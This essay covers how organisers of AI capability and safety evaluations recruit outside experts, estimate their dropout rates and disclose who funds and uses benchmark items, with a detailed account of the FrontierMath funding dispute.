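# Keeping outside experts engaged in large AI safety evaluations

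## What outside experts do in AI safety evaluations

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI model a series of questions or tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. They call each question or task an item. For most items, they score the model's answer against an answer key, which is the answer they have recorded as correct. Some evaluations measure general ability in areas such as mathematics or office work. Others test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or giving useful help with a pathogen.

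Safety decisions draw on these tests because they have to be made before a model has done any harm to learn from. OpenAI, for instance, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability when the model launched in November 2026. Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, said that its own results supported the rating (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). At Anthropic, trials of how far a model could help novices towards acquiring a bioweapon contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4 (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). A test score is still not a measurement of danger, and AISI itself calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

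Few organisations could employ everyone they need to make a large AI safety evaluation, so they use outside experts, specialists who work on an evaluation but aren't employed by the organisation running it. A test may cover a hundred subjects, or go so deep into one branch of mathematics that a single problem takes a researcher in that branch several hours and a mathematician from a neighbouring branch may be unable to check it. Developers also use whole tests made by others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, bases part of its biology section on two tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

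### The five jobs

Experts first write the test questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a public set of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Each contributor had to submit a question, its answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and their own name and institution (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). One ecology question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Only someone who knows hummingbird anatomy could have written it, though a program can check the answer instantly.

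In cyber security, an item can be an entire computer network. AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that experts build for a model to attack. It spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak route planted by the builders. Zero Energy has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so it has no answer key in the ordinary sense, and the model succeeds if it finds a way in that nobody planned.

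Reviewers are experts who check items written by others. The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees in the relevant field and worked in two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers scored each question against a rubric and helped its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose which of the better questions to include. For Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of the network.

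Grading needs experts when a program cannot match the answer against a key. GDPval, an OpenAI test built from the real work of 44 occupations, has models produce work such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Referees, the experts who grade a model's answers, came from the occupation in question. They saw the request with two or more unlabelled pieces of work and ranked them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that each comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons per task, each model needs 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year of one person's time if the referees make each comparison separately. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. This is close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues still do not treat the grader as a full substitute.

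A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same items. Without one, a score of 60% on a specialist test is hard to interpret. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, one of the SecureBio tests, covers practical laboratory knowledge about pathogens such as influenza viruses and poxviruses. Zhang and colleagues describe the expert baselines for this kind of test. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had not seen before, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. On the pathogen test they scored 31%. This is better than it sounds, because an expert had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and even four statements allow 2^4 = 16 possible answers.

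By November 2026, models had scored well above that baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models on the pathogen test, all between 48.3% and 61%. The comparison is rough because the experts answered only questions matched to their specialism, while the models took the whole test. This probably helped the experts, though the time limit and the ban on asking a colleague put them at a disadvantage.

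A model's score on a written test may also not show how useful it would be in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on a virology workflow in a real laboratory. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The models dated from mid-2025 and today's are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model that outscores experts on a written test can replace them in laboratory work.

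The fifth job is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its weaknesses. A virologist might spend a day asking a model for help it is supposed to refuse, trying different pretexts and noting which ones work. The virologist then has to judge whether the resulting advice is any good, which a layperson can't do because a fluent wrong protocol looks much like a right one. Skill at attacking models doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. Zhang and colleagues rightly classed the expert red-teamers among their participants as biology novices.

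### Four ways of organising the work

An open call invites anyone qualified to submit items, usually with prizes or authorship as the reward. Humanity's Last Exam offered both and drew nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Its organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to write a question, of which about 13,000 passed the difficulty filter, which admits an item only if current models answer it wrongly. An open call brings in a wider range of contributors than a recruiter could plan for, but organisers have to sift through many more submissions than they can use.

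For a commissioned benchmark, an organisation chooses specialists and asks them to write items to a specification. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 338 very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI discloses in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

Academics can also organise an evaluation among themselves, relying largely on goodwill and professional networks. In First Proof, mathematicians from four American universities collected ten research problems that their colleagues had solved but not published, and gave them to four AI systems. Thirty specialists then refereed the systems' proofs (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each referee received modest research funding, so they were not strictly volunteers.

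Data vendors hire experts as contractors to produce or grade material for AI developers. One vendor, Mercor, places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies that want their judgement to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, as reported in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature.

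Much of what vendors sell is used to train models. Testing is a smaller part of their business, and a contractor may not be able to tell whether a given task is for training or testing. The four forms also overlap. Scale AI, a vendor, co-organised the open call for Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI thanks unnamed "vendor partners" for their part in GDPval.

### General tests and safety

Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, First Proof and GDPval test general capabilities and were not designed to measure danger. Humanity's Last Exam even prohibited questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Among the examples here, only the pathogen test and Zero Energy measure dangerous capabilities.

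General tests still matter for safety, mainly because dangerous skills tend to develop alongside ordinary ones. After testing GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, AISI concluded that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a jump in a model's score on a general test is a reason to run the dangerous-capability tests again. Safety studies can also reuse questions from general tests, as Zhang and colleagues did with Humanity's Last Exam in their biosecurity study.

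A general score is only indirect evidence of a risk, though. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. The general tests are still useful for learning how to run these projects, because they involve the same kinds of people doing the same jobs. They are also often better documented than the dangerous-capability tests, whose makers have good reasons to withhold details.

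### Why one round of work is not enough

Organisers need outside experts to return after they have built an evaluation. The most obvious reason is that models improve until the tests are too easy. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network, for the first time. AISI built harder ranges in response, including Zero Energy. The first time AISI tried the models on it, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

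Filtering questions for difficulty keeps a test hard only briefly, because the filter selects questions that the models available at the time get wrong. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best of the eight models in its results table scored 13.4%. Its makers already thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year.

Test items also become unusable when they leak. Partway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and from LAB-Bench, a biology test, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more on other tests. The makers of many evaluations therefore withhold some items or answers, called a held-out set, from AI developers so that nobody can tune a model on them. Once held-out items leak, someone with the right knowledge has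 to write new ones.

Key errors, which are flaws in an item or its answer key that make a correct answer score as wrong or the reverse, can go unnoticed for a long time. On 12 June 2026, about a year and a half after the first paper on FrontierMath, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, all of which experts had written and vetted. Repairs on this scale require people who understand the individual problems. A problem's author usually understands it best, but may have moved on by then.

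Organisers cannot always replace an expert who drops out. To get three referees for each of ten problems, First Proof asked the problems' authors for names and then sent out several rounds of invitations. In a small field, the people who can judge an answer may also be the people who wrote the question, or their close colleagues, so money alone may not be enough to find a replacement.

### How far citizen science is a guide

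Citizen science, in which members of the public do part of the research, usually unpaid, has faced some of these difficulties for much longer, as have large scientific collaborations whose papers list hundreds of authors. Much of their experience applies to AI safety evaluations because the organiser in each case depends on people in many places whom it can't give orders to. It has to divide the work into pieces that one person can do alone, have more than one person check each piece, and give people a reason to return. Research on why such contributors join, slow down and stop is a sensible place to start.

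The analogy is weakest on the supply of people. Volunteers can learn to sort wildlife photographs in minutes, so they are easy to replace, and agreement among many amateurs can often stand in for one professional's judgement. Even a large group of amateurs cannot referee a proof about stochastic differential equations. A dropout rate that would barely affect a photograph project could leave an evaluation with nobody to grade a whole field. Large collaborations also rely on scarce specialists, but their members' employers usually count the project as part of the job, while the employer of an outside expert on an AI evaluation often does not.

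AI safety evaluations also differ from citizen science projects in their secrecy. Citizen science projects commonly let volunteers see and talk about what they helped make, which is part of the appeal. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, and the experts who wrote the other 326 cannot share their problems without spoiling them. First Proof asked its authors not to discuss their problems with any AI system before release, unless the provider guaranteed that it would retain no data.

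Companies often use the results, so experts can be less sure what their work is for than someone who counts birds for a conservation survey. An expert who writes a hard chemistry question may be helping to warn the public about a model, helping its developer improve the next one, or both. Because of this concern, First Proof had its problem authors confirm that they would do no work for AI companies from March to September 2026. At Mercor, one contractor in the 凤凰网 feature wrote model answers for a chatbot without learning whose it was, and the managers referred only to "the client".

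## Estimating how many experts will drop out

An organiser has to decide how many experts to recruit before knowing how many will stay. Recruiting too few may leave nobody to grade the last round of answers, while recruiting too many means there isn't enough work for everyone in the early rounds. The calculation is simple but depends on a believable return rate. The most useful published figures come from volunteer science and expert surveys rather than from AI evaluations.

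### What to count

Attrition is the loss of contributors over the life of a project. The return rate is the share of contributors in one round who take part in the next. If 50 people referee answers in the first round and 35 of them return for the second, the return rate is 70%. Concentration of effort is how unevenly contributors share the work.

Organisers can calculate all of these from a contribution log, a table with one row per invitation. Each row needs the person, subfield, round, number of items completed, and dates of the invitation, reply and finished work.

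Each person needs the same identifier in the log every time. *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* (2026) describes a Delphi panel, a survey that the same experts answer several times, with feedback on the group's answers between rounds. The researchers could see that 14 of 21 radiologists came back for the second round, but they made the later rounds anonymous, so they could not tell who left after that. Giving each participant a number at sign-up, as in the protocol for *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)*, avoids this problem.

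It is also easy to overestimate how many experts return by dividing by the number invited instead of the number who answered the previous round. *An Exploration of Factors Related to Dissemination of and Exposure to Internet-Delivered Behavior Change Interventions*, another Delphi study, gives a response rate of 67% for its third round, because 59 of the 88 people invited replied. But 93 people had answered the second round. Five of them got no invitation to the third, because three had resigned and two had left no contact details. The return rate is therefore 59/93, or 63%.

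Those five people also show why the log should record how each person was lost. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of attrition in long-running surveys, separates failing to locate people, failing to contact them and failing to get them to take part. An organiser can prevent the first kind of loss by asking for a second email address, but that won't help keep someone who has no time.

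An expert who misses one round hasn't always dropped out. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* asks paid forecasters to complete at least 80% of the surveys in each six-month period, so a member can skip one in five and still meet the requirement. An evaluation needs a similar rule for deciding who has dropped out, or two people reading the same log will get different dropout figures.

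For concentration, the easiest measure is the share of all work done by the busiest 10% of contributors. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes everyone into account. It is 0 when all contributors do the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group does everything. With n contributors in order from least to most active, and x_i the number of items completed by the i-th, it is:

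G = 2(1·x_1 + 2·x_2 + … + n·x_n) / (n × total items) − (n + 1)/n

If five reviewers check 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 items, the rank-weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 75 = 89, so the Gini coefficient is G = 178/100 − 6/5 = 0.58. In a group this small, reporting that one person did 75% of the checking is more useful than reporting the coefficient.

### Volunteers on Zooniverse

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers do small research tasks, such as classifying images of galaxies or transcribing old ships' logbooks. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) covers the seven projects that started there in 2010. It uses daily records of how long each of 100,386 volunteers worked and how many tasks they completed during a project's first 180 days.

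On average, 27% of a project's volunteers returned on another day, with individual projects ranging from 17% to 40%. The 73% who never returned did 15% of the work, and the busiest 10% did 79%. The average Gini coefficient for the division of work among volunteers was 0.85.

Even committed volunteers slowed down. Among the 4% who were active on at least seven days, the average gap between active days grew from 5.2 days between the first and second to 8.3 days between the sixth and seventh. Total activity on the projects also declined, because new volunteers kept arriving but did not replace all the work that the first week's recruits stopped doing. Activity jumped occasionally, typically after the organisers publicised the project or the press covered it.

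The 27% is a poor basis for planning an expert panel because it is best read as a figure for people who made no commitment. Signing up took a few seconds, and the volunteers had not promised to return. The measure also slightly overstates dropout, because someone who joined on day 179 had almost no time to return, and someone who moved to another Zooniverse project counted as lost to the first. The concentration of effort is more likely to carry over to an expert panel, since Sauermann and Franzoni cite similarly uneven figures for Wikipedia and open-source software.

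In *Storm Crowds*, Barbosu and Gans (2017) studied a format change on Zooniverse that made contributions harder to split into parts. Contributions per volunteer fell, but anonymous volunteers made more complete contributions than before, and these were of high quality. Registered volunteers made as many complete contributions as before. The total per person alone would have suggested that engagement was getting worse. For an evaluation, this is a reason to count finished, usable items and to be careful when comparing rounds in which the task size changed.

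Averages can also hide very different habits. *What Do We Know about Young Volunteers?* sorted just 104 young Zooniverse users into five patterns of participation.

### Experts who agreed to take part

The closest parallel to a long evaluation is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast risks from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI in four stages, and were partly rewarded with money. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

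The organisers' 2023 working paper put attrition at roughly 34% over four months, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the paper's versions. Experts dropped out much more often than superforecasters. Only 39 of 80 experts completed all four stages, a loss of 51%, compared with 72 of 89 superforecasters, a loss of 19%. If each group's dropout rate was constant over the three steps between stages, about 79% of experts and 93% of superforecasters returned each time.

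This gap matters for evaluations, which mostly need people like the experts. Superforecasters already spent their spare time on forecasting tournaments, while for specialists this was an unusual and demanding commitment on top of a job. That explanation is a guess, but it fits what some participants said afterwards about how much effort the tournament took. Some participants also did less as the months went on without formally leaving, which a count of finishers would miss.

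The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), spreads the work over monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's target as the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between mid-August and mid-September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. By 2026 the panel had reached its ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes.

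That 277 is the number of experts who answered one wave, which isn't enough to calculate a return rate. If 277 experts also answered the next wave, they could be the same people, or 200 of them plus 77 replacements. Similarly, if an evaluation publishes only the number of referees in each round, readers can't tell how many dropped out.

Delphi studies often report how many experts dropped out between rounds, and the rates vary widely. In *Beyond the canvas* (2026), a study on identifying artistic talent, 120 experts answered the first round, 111 the second and 107 the third, so 89% stayed to the end. Of the nine who left after the first round, five said they had no time, three gave personal reasons and one had lost interest. In *What should we know about dementia in the 21st Century?*, the panel shrank from 19 experts to 17 and then 15, so 79% stayed. The radiologists' panel kept only 67%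 over a single transition between rounds.

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who use Delphi surveys in health, attributes differences in dropout rates to holidays, the length of the questionnaire, the time between rounds and how participants were recruited. One panel of fewer than ten known experts lost nobody. Another, which invited researchers who had published trials, lost two of its 12 members (17%). Researchers know less about why individuals leave. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) found that most of the published studies it reviewed did not discuss the reasons.

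The rule of thumb that losing up to 20% of a panel is acceptable is not much help to an evaluation. Losing 20% is harmless if the remaining experts can do all the work, but it may be very damaging if the missing people include everyone who knows virology. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set* (2025) repeats the rule but notes that no strict threshold exists.

### From a return rate to a recruitment target

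Suppose an evaluation needs 30 referees in its third round, as many as First Proof used. If 60% of referees return for each new round, the first round needs 30 / 0.6² = 83.3, or 84 referees after rounding up. In general, a project that needs T people in round k, with a constant return rate r, must start with T / r^(k−1). If the rate changes from round to round, the organiser divides T by each rate in turn.

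Here is the same calculation with dropout rates from the evidence. If a panel's loss covers more than one step, the rate is the constant per-step rate that would produce the same total loss.

| Source of the return rate | Rate per step | First round needed for 30 in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 60% | 84 |
| Zooniverse volunteers (Sauermann and Franzoni) | 27% | 412 |
| Radiologists' Delphi panel | 66.7% | 68 |
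| Experts in the forecasting tournament | 78.7% | 49 |
| Dementia Delphi panel | 88.9% | 38 |
| Artistic talent Delphi panel | 94.4% | 34 |

For referees or reviewers, it seems sensible to start by assuming a dropout rate between those of the radiologists and the tournament experts, which means recruiting roughly 50 to 70 people. The best Delphi figures are probably too optimistic, because filling in a questionnaire is much less work than refereeing a proof or comparing several long documents.

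The formula gives the number of starters needed to have 30 people left on average. If 84 people start and each independently has a 36% chance of reaching the third round, there is about a 43% chance that fewer than 30 will remain. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the organiser would need around 100 starters. Even 100 is optimistic, because experts don't drop out independently. A conference deadline or the end of a university term can cause a dozen people from the same field to leave in the same week.

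The return rate is uncertain, and squaring it increases the uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval around the radiologists' 14 out of 21 runs from about 45% to 83%. An organiser needs about 45 people in the first round if the true rate is 83%, but nearly 150 if it is 45%. A project should therefore replace the radiologists' rate with its own as soon as its second round is complete, and reserve some money for recruitment until then.

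Recruiting 84 people will also take more than 84 invitations. The dementia researchers approached 38 experts to get their first 19, and none of those they invited in France, Malaysia, Singapore or Hong Kong replied. At the same 50% acceptance rate, recruiting 84 people would take 168 invitations.

The organiser can also recruit in stages instead of recruiting everyone at the start. If each round needs 30 referees and 60% return, the organiser can begin with 30 and add 12 new people before each later round, for a total of 54 over three rounds. Only about 11 of the third-round referees will have been there from the beginning. This hardly matters if every round involves separate items, but it is a serious problem if the purpose is to compare a model graded in the first round with one graded in the third, because the new referees may be stricter. Newcomers may also be slower. On six of the seven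 Zooniverse projects, the busiest volunteers worked faster than the rest, and Sauermann and Franzoni found signs that they had learned to do so over repeated visits.

### When a subfield has five qualified people

These calculations assume that there are always more people to invite, which may not be true in a narrow specialism. If a subfield has only five qualified people and all of them agree to join, a 60% return rate leaves an expected 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 people in the third round. There is an 11% chance that nobody will be left, and only a 25% chance that at least three people will be.

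If each of the five has only a 50% chance of accepting the first invitation, the expected number in the third round falls to 0.9. The chance of having nobody rises to 37%, and the chance of having three referees drops to about 4%. The odds are worse if one of the five wrote the item.

By the formula, an organiser who wants three referees in the third round would recruit nine at the start, but this subfield has only five. To have a 90% chance of keeping at least three of them, the project would need a return rate of about 87% per round. That is higher than the rate among the tournament's experts, though some Delphi panels have done better. The organiser can try to raise the rate, which a later section covers, or change the plan. The experts could do all the grading in one sitting, or the organiser could accept two referees in the subfield and report this in the results. The organiser could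 also leave the subfield out, which is better than discovering in the third round that nobody can grade it.

A study that looks large enough overall can still have very few experts in some subfields. In *An Exploration of Factors*, 88 people received invitations to the third round, but only six of them worked in e-marketing and communication, and four of those replied. An organiser should therefore calculate the numbers for each subfield separately, because extra chemists can't make up for a shortage of virologists.

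### Which departures do harm

Much of the dropout recorded in a project's log is harmless. Someone who wrote one good question for Humanity's Last Exam and never returned may have given the project everything it asked for. Counting that person as a retention failure would encourage the organisers to try to bring back people they have no work for. In the Zooniverse figures, most volunteers came only once, and together they did little of the work.

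Going by the Zooniverse averages, a person in the busiest 10% did about 34 times as much work as a person outside it. An attrition rate that counts every departure equally can therefore look steady while a project loses most of its capacity. It helps to also calculate a rate weighted by work, which is the share of the last round's items that came from people who have since left.

Neither version identifies experts who cannot be replaced. A reviewer who checks only four items a year may be the only one able to check them, so work in that subfield would stop if the reviewer left. An organiser can find such people by asking, for each subfield, what would happen if each active expert left tomorrow. Any subfield with only one active reviewer needs a second before the next round starts. The results can also be biased if mostly one kind of expert leaves, even if enough people remain to finish the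 work.

An expert's departure can do no harm at first but cause problems later if an item needs repair, as many in FrontierMath did. Contributors who have finished should therefore leave a full written solution and an address that will still work in two years.

### Early warnings

People usually slow down before they stop. They may take a week to reply instead of two days, or leave longer gaps between finished items, as the most active Zooniverse volunteers did. It is best to compare experts with their own earlier behaviour, since some reliable ones have always answered late. One slow reply in August means very little, but two slow rounds in a row are a reason to write and ask.

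Asking experts how likely they are to continue takes little effort. AmeriSpeak, an American survey panel, asks its members how likely they are to take part in future surveys, with four answers from "not at all" to "extremely likely". Kolenikov combined these answers with changes in each person's participation to predict who would drop out, using records of 3,366 members and 65,277 invitations. An evaluation with 40 referees has far too little data for such a model, but its organizers can still ask the question at the end of each round and follow up with anyone who says they are less likely to continue than before.

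NORC's *The Lifecycle of a Probability Panelist* describes a "honeymoon" of about six to nine months on the AmeriSpeak panel, followed by a slower decline in participation. The timing may be different for specialists, since AmeriSpeak draws its members from the general public. But a two-year project shouldn't assume that the return rate from its first few months will hold.

When organisers have to send more invitations to get each acceptance, it suggests that the supply of willing experts is running out. If they needed two invitations for each new reviewer in a subfield last year and need five now, they have probably approached most of the people who were likely to agree. They have to count first-time invitations separately from repeat ones, because people who have taken part before are much more likely to say yes, and their acceptances can hide the change.

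When some reviewers go quiet, organisers tend to send their items to whoever still answers quickly, so total output can stay level for months while the load on the busiest people grows. Organisers can detect this by using the log to calculate the share of items that the two busiest reviewers handled in each subfield and round. If that share rises from 40% to 70%, the project has come to depend on two people who are now doing much more than they agreed to.

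## Telling experts who pays for the work and who will use it

Experts decide whether to join an evaluation largely on the basis of what its organiser tells them. Someone who writes chemistry questions for a nonprofit, and learns a year later that an AI developer owns them, may feel misled even if nobody lied. An organiser can prevent most disputes of this kind by answering seven questions before an expert agrees to anything:

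- Who is paying, including any company that pays through another organisation?
- Who will own the items and their solutions?
- Who will see the items, and who will see the solutions?
- What may each of them do with the material?
- What does the expert have to keep secret, and for how long?
- What will the organiser publish, and what may the expert publish?
- What happens if any of these answers changes?

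Experts need to know whether a developer will use their items for testing, tuning or training. Testing means running a model on the items and reporting the score. Tuning means checking the score repeatedly during development and keeping the changes that raise it. In training, the model learns from the items directly. An expert may be glad to help with testing but object to training, and a promise about training doesn't cover tuning. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post from January 2025, therefore recommends a written agreement that covers all three.

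Experts also have their own unpublished ideas to protect, since an item they write may contain one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the result, and that the dispute bears on whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. An expert who writes an original problem and a full solution for a company-funded test has at least as much reason to ask whether it is safe to share them.

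### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented case of failing to answer these questions is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the first version in 2024. They signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A contractor on the project later wrote that Epoch AI had also told contributors not to email the problems or type them into online tools such as Overleaf, an editor for mathematical papers.

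These rules had the sensible purpose of stopping AI companies from obtaining the problems and training on them. They also gave the mathematicians good reason to think no AI company had the problems. The contractor wrote that most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

The first version of the FrontierMath paper appeared on 7 November 2024 and did not mention who had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model that had scored 25.2% on the benchmark when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or already had many of the solutions.

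In January 2025 the contractor complained publicly that many of the mathematicians still knew nothing about OpenAI's part in the project. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Besiroglu said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Later that month Epoch AI published an official statement giving more of the contract's terms.

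Mathematicians disagreed about how serious this was. *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025) started an online discussion in which Jason Rute, an AI researcher, wrote that Epoch AI had made a huge mistake but that people were being too hard on it. Joseph Myers pointed out that research grants in mathematics are normally public and that papers acknowledge them, so secret funding was bound to look suspicious. Kevin Buzzard had told the journal *Science* that progress on the benchmark would mean "game over for mathematicians", and now felt that he had been "tricked" into saying it. But naming the funder would not have resolved the whole grievance, part of which, as Rute understood it, was that about a quarter of the problems were much easier than the publicity had suggested.

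### What OpenAI received

Epoch AI's official statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for the problems it owns, except for the solutions to 50, which it would not receive. Those 50 appear to be part of the 300, because the benchmark's base set had exactly 300 problems until Epoch AI removed five in June 2026. If so, OpenAI was to have about 250 solutions.

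Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. Other developers could therefore get a score but, unlike OpenAI, could not study the problems behind it.

Epoch AI withheld the 50 solutions so that it could test models against answers that no developer had. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer calls this an illusion, since OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. The cost would not have stopped OpenAI. Epoch AI reportedly paid $300 to $1,000 for each problem in the first version, and later offered $7,500 for harder ones. Even at $7,500 each, 50 solutions would cost $375,000.

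But OpenAI would have to cheat deliberately to do this. Withholding the solutions still helps keep a file of answers from ending up in the training data by accident. Withholding the problems as well would be safer, but testing a company's model usually means sending the problems to its servers. That is why First Proof's organisers cared whether AI providers retained data.

The protection also came late, because Epoch AI had not finished the 50-problem set when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he believed the score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch AI was at least able to test a later OpenAI model, o4-mini. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that by April 2025 Glazer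 had found that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems.

### Two explanations for the silence

Besiroglu's reply and the official statement give different impressions of why the mathematicians didn't know about the funding. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. The official statement says the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

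Both can be true if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from mentioning an unnamed AI company. Besiroglu's full reply supports this reading, because he added that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that it had funding from an AI lab, but not which one.

Besiroglu's reply admits to a bad negotiation and inconsistent communication. The official statement makes clear that the contract did not force Epoch AI to keep the details from every contributor, as readers of the reply alone might assume. It admits that many contributors were unaware of the details and that Epoch AI should have told them more systematically. It doesn't say whether Epoch AI could have named OpenAI to them in confidence or told them who would own the problems and see the solutions, or why nobody made sure that they all heard about the sponsor.

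The contract is an even weaker excuse for Epoch AI's failure to explain the ownership and access terms after 20 December. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the benchmark's launch in November, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It acknowledges that it announced the partnership at that point without explaining those terms, and it explained them only a month later, after a public complaint.

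In June 2025 the organisation's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a shorter account in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), which describes the mistake as disclosing the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who asked. This is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's remark that Epoch AI had not named the lab, unless the people who asked got only a partial answer. Either way, answering only those who ask is a poor policy, because experts who trust the organiser are less likely to ask than those who already suspect that a company is involved.

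### Why a verbal promise was not enough

A promise not to train on the problems did not cover everything that worried contributors. *Some lessons* explains that a developer could still benefit by using the problems to check a second model that judges each step of a mathematical argument, and then using that judge to improve the main model. The post doesn't claim that OpenAI did this. A literal reading of the promise would also have allowed tuning.

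Contributors could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its word, either. One wrote that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside the company could verify compliance and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. A written contract would still have helped, because both sides would have had to say whether tuning counted, and a company that broke it would face a greater legal risk if an employee exposed the breach.

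Nothing revealed during the dispute showed that OpenAI had broken the promise. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, which would rule out tuning as well. Rute argued that people had for years trusted developers who said they tried not to train on other benchmarks, so it was odd to stop now. OpenAI also had a reason not to train on the problems, since that would have ruined one of the few mathematics tests its models still did poorly on.

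These are good reasons to think that the o3 score was roughly honest. They are less useful to a mathematician who is deciding whether to write another problem and has to consider what OpenAI might do with it in two years. McAleese's statement covered two models, and the verbal promise had no published end date or definition of training.

### Whether developer access speeds up AI

Some critics would have objected to the deal even if everyone had known about it. They argued that giving a developer a copy of a benchmark turns a tool for warning about AI capabilities into a target for development. Developers improve their models by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work. To see which work, they need good tests that are hard enough that scores can still rise, and such tests are scarce.

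If Epoch AI alone had the problems and ran them on each new release, OpenAI would learn only one score per model, after the model was finished. With its own copy of the problems, OpenAI could test small experimental models as often as it liked. An expert who wrote a problem to warn the public about rapid progress might then have sped up that progress slightly.

One reply is that the effect is probably small. A commenter on *Some lessons* argued that FrontierMath would have saved OpenAI only a little time, because OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems as a test or hire mathematicians directly. The post's author doubted that set-aside training data would work as well, but agreed that hiring mathematicians wouldn't have taken long.

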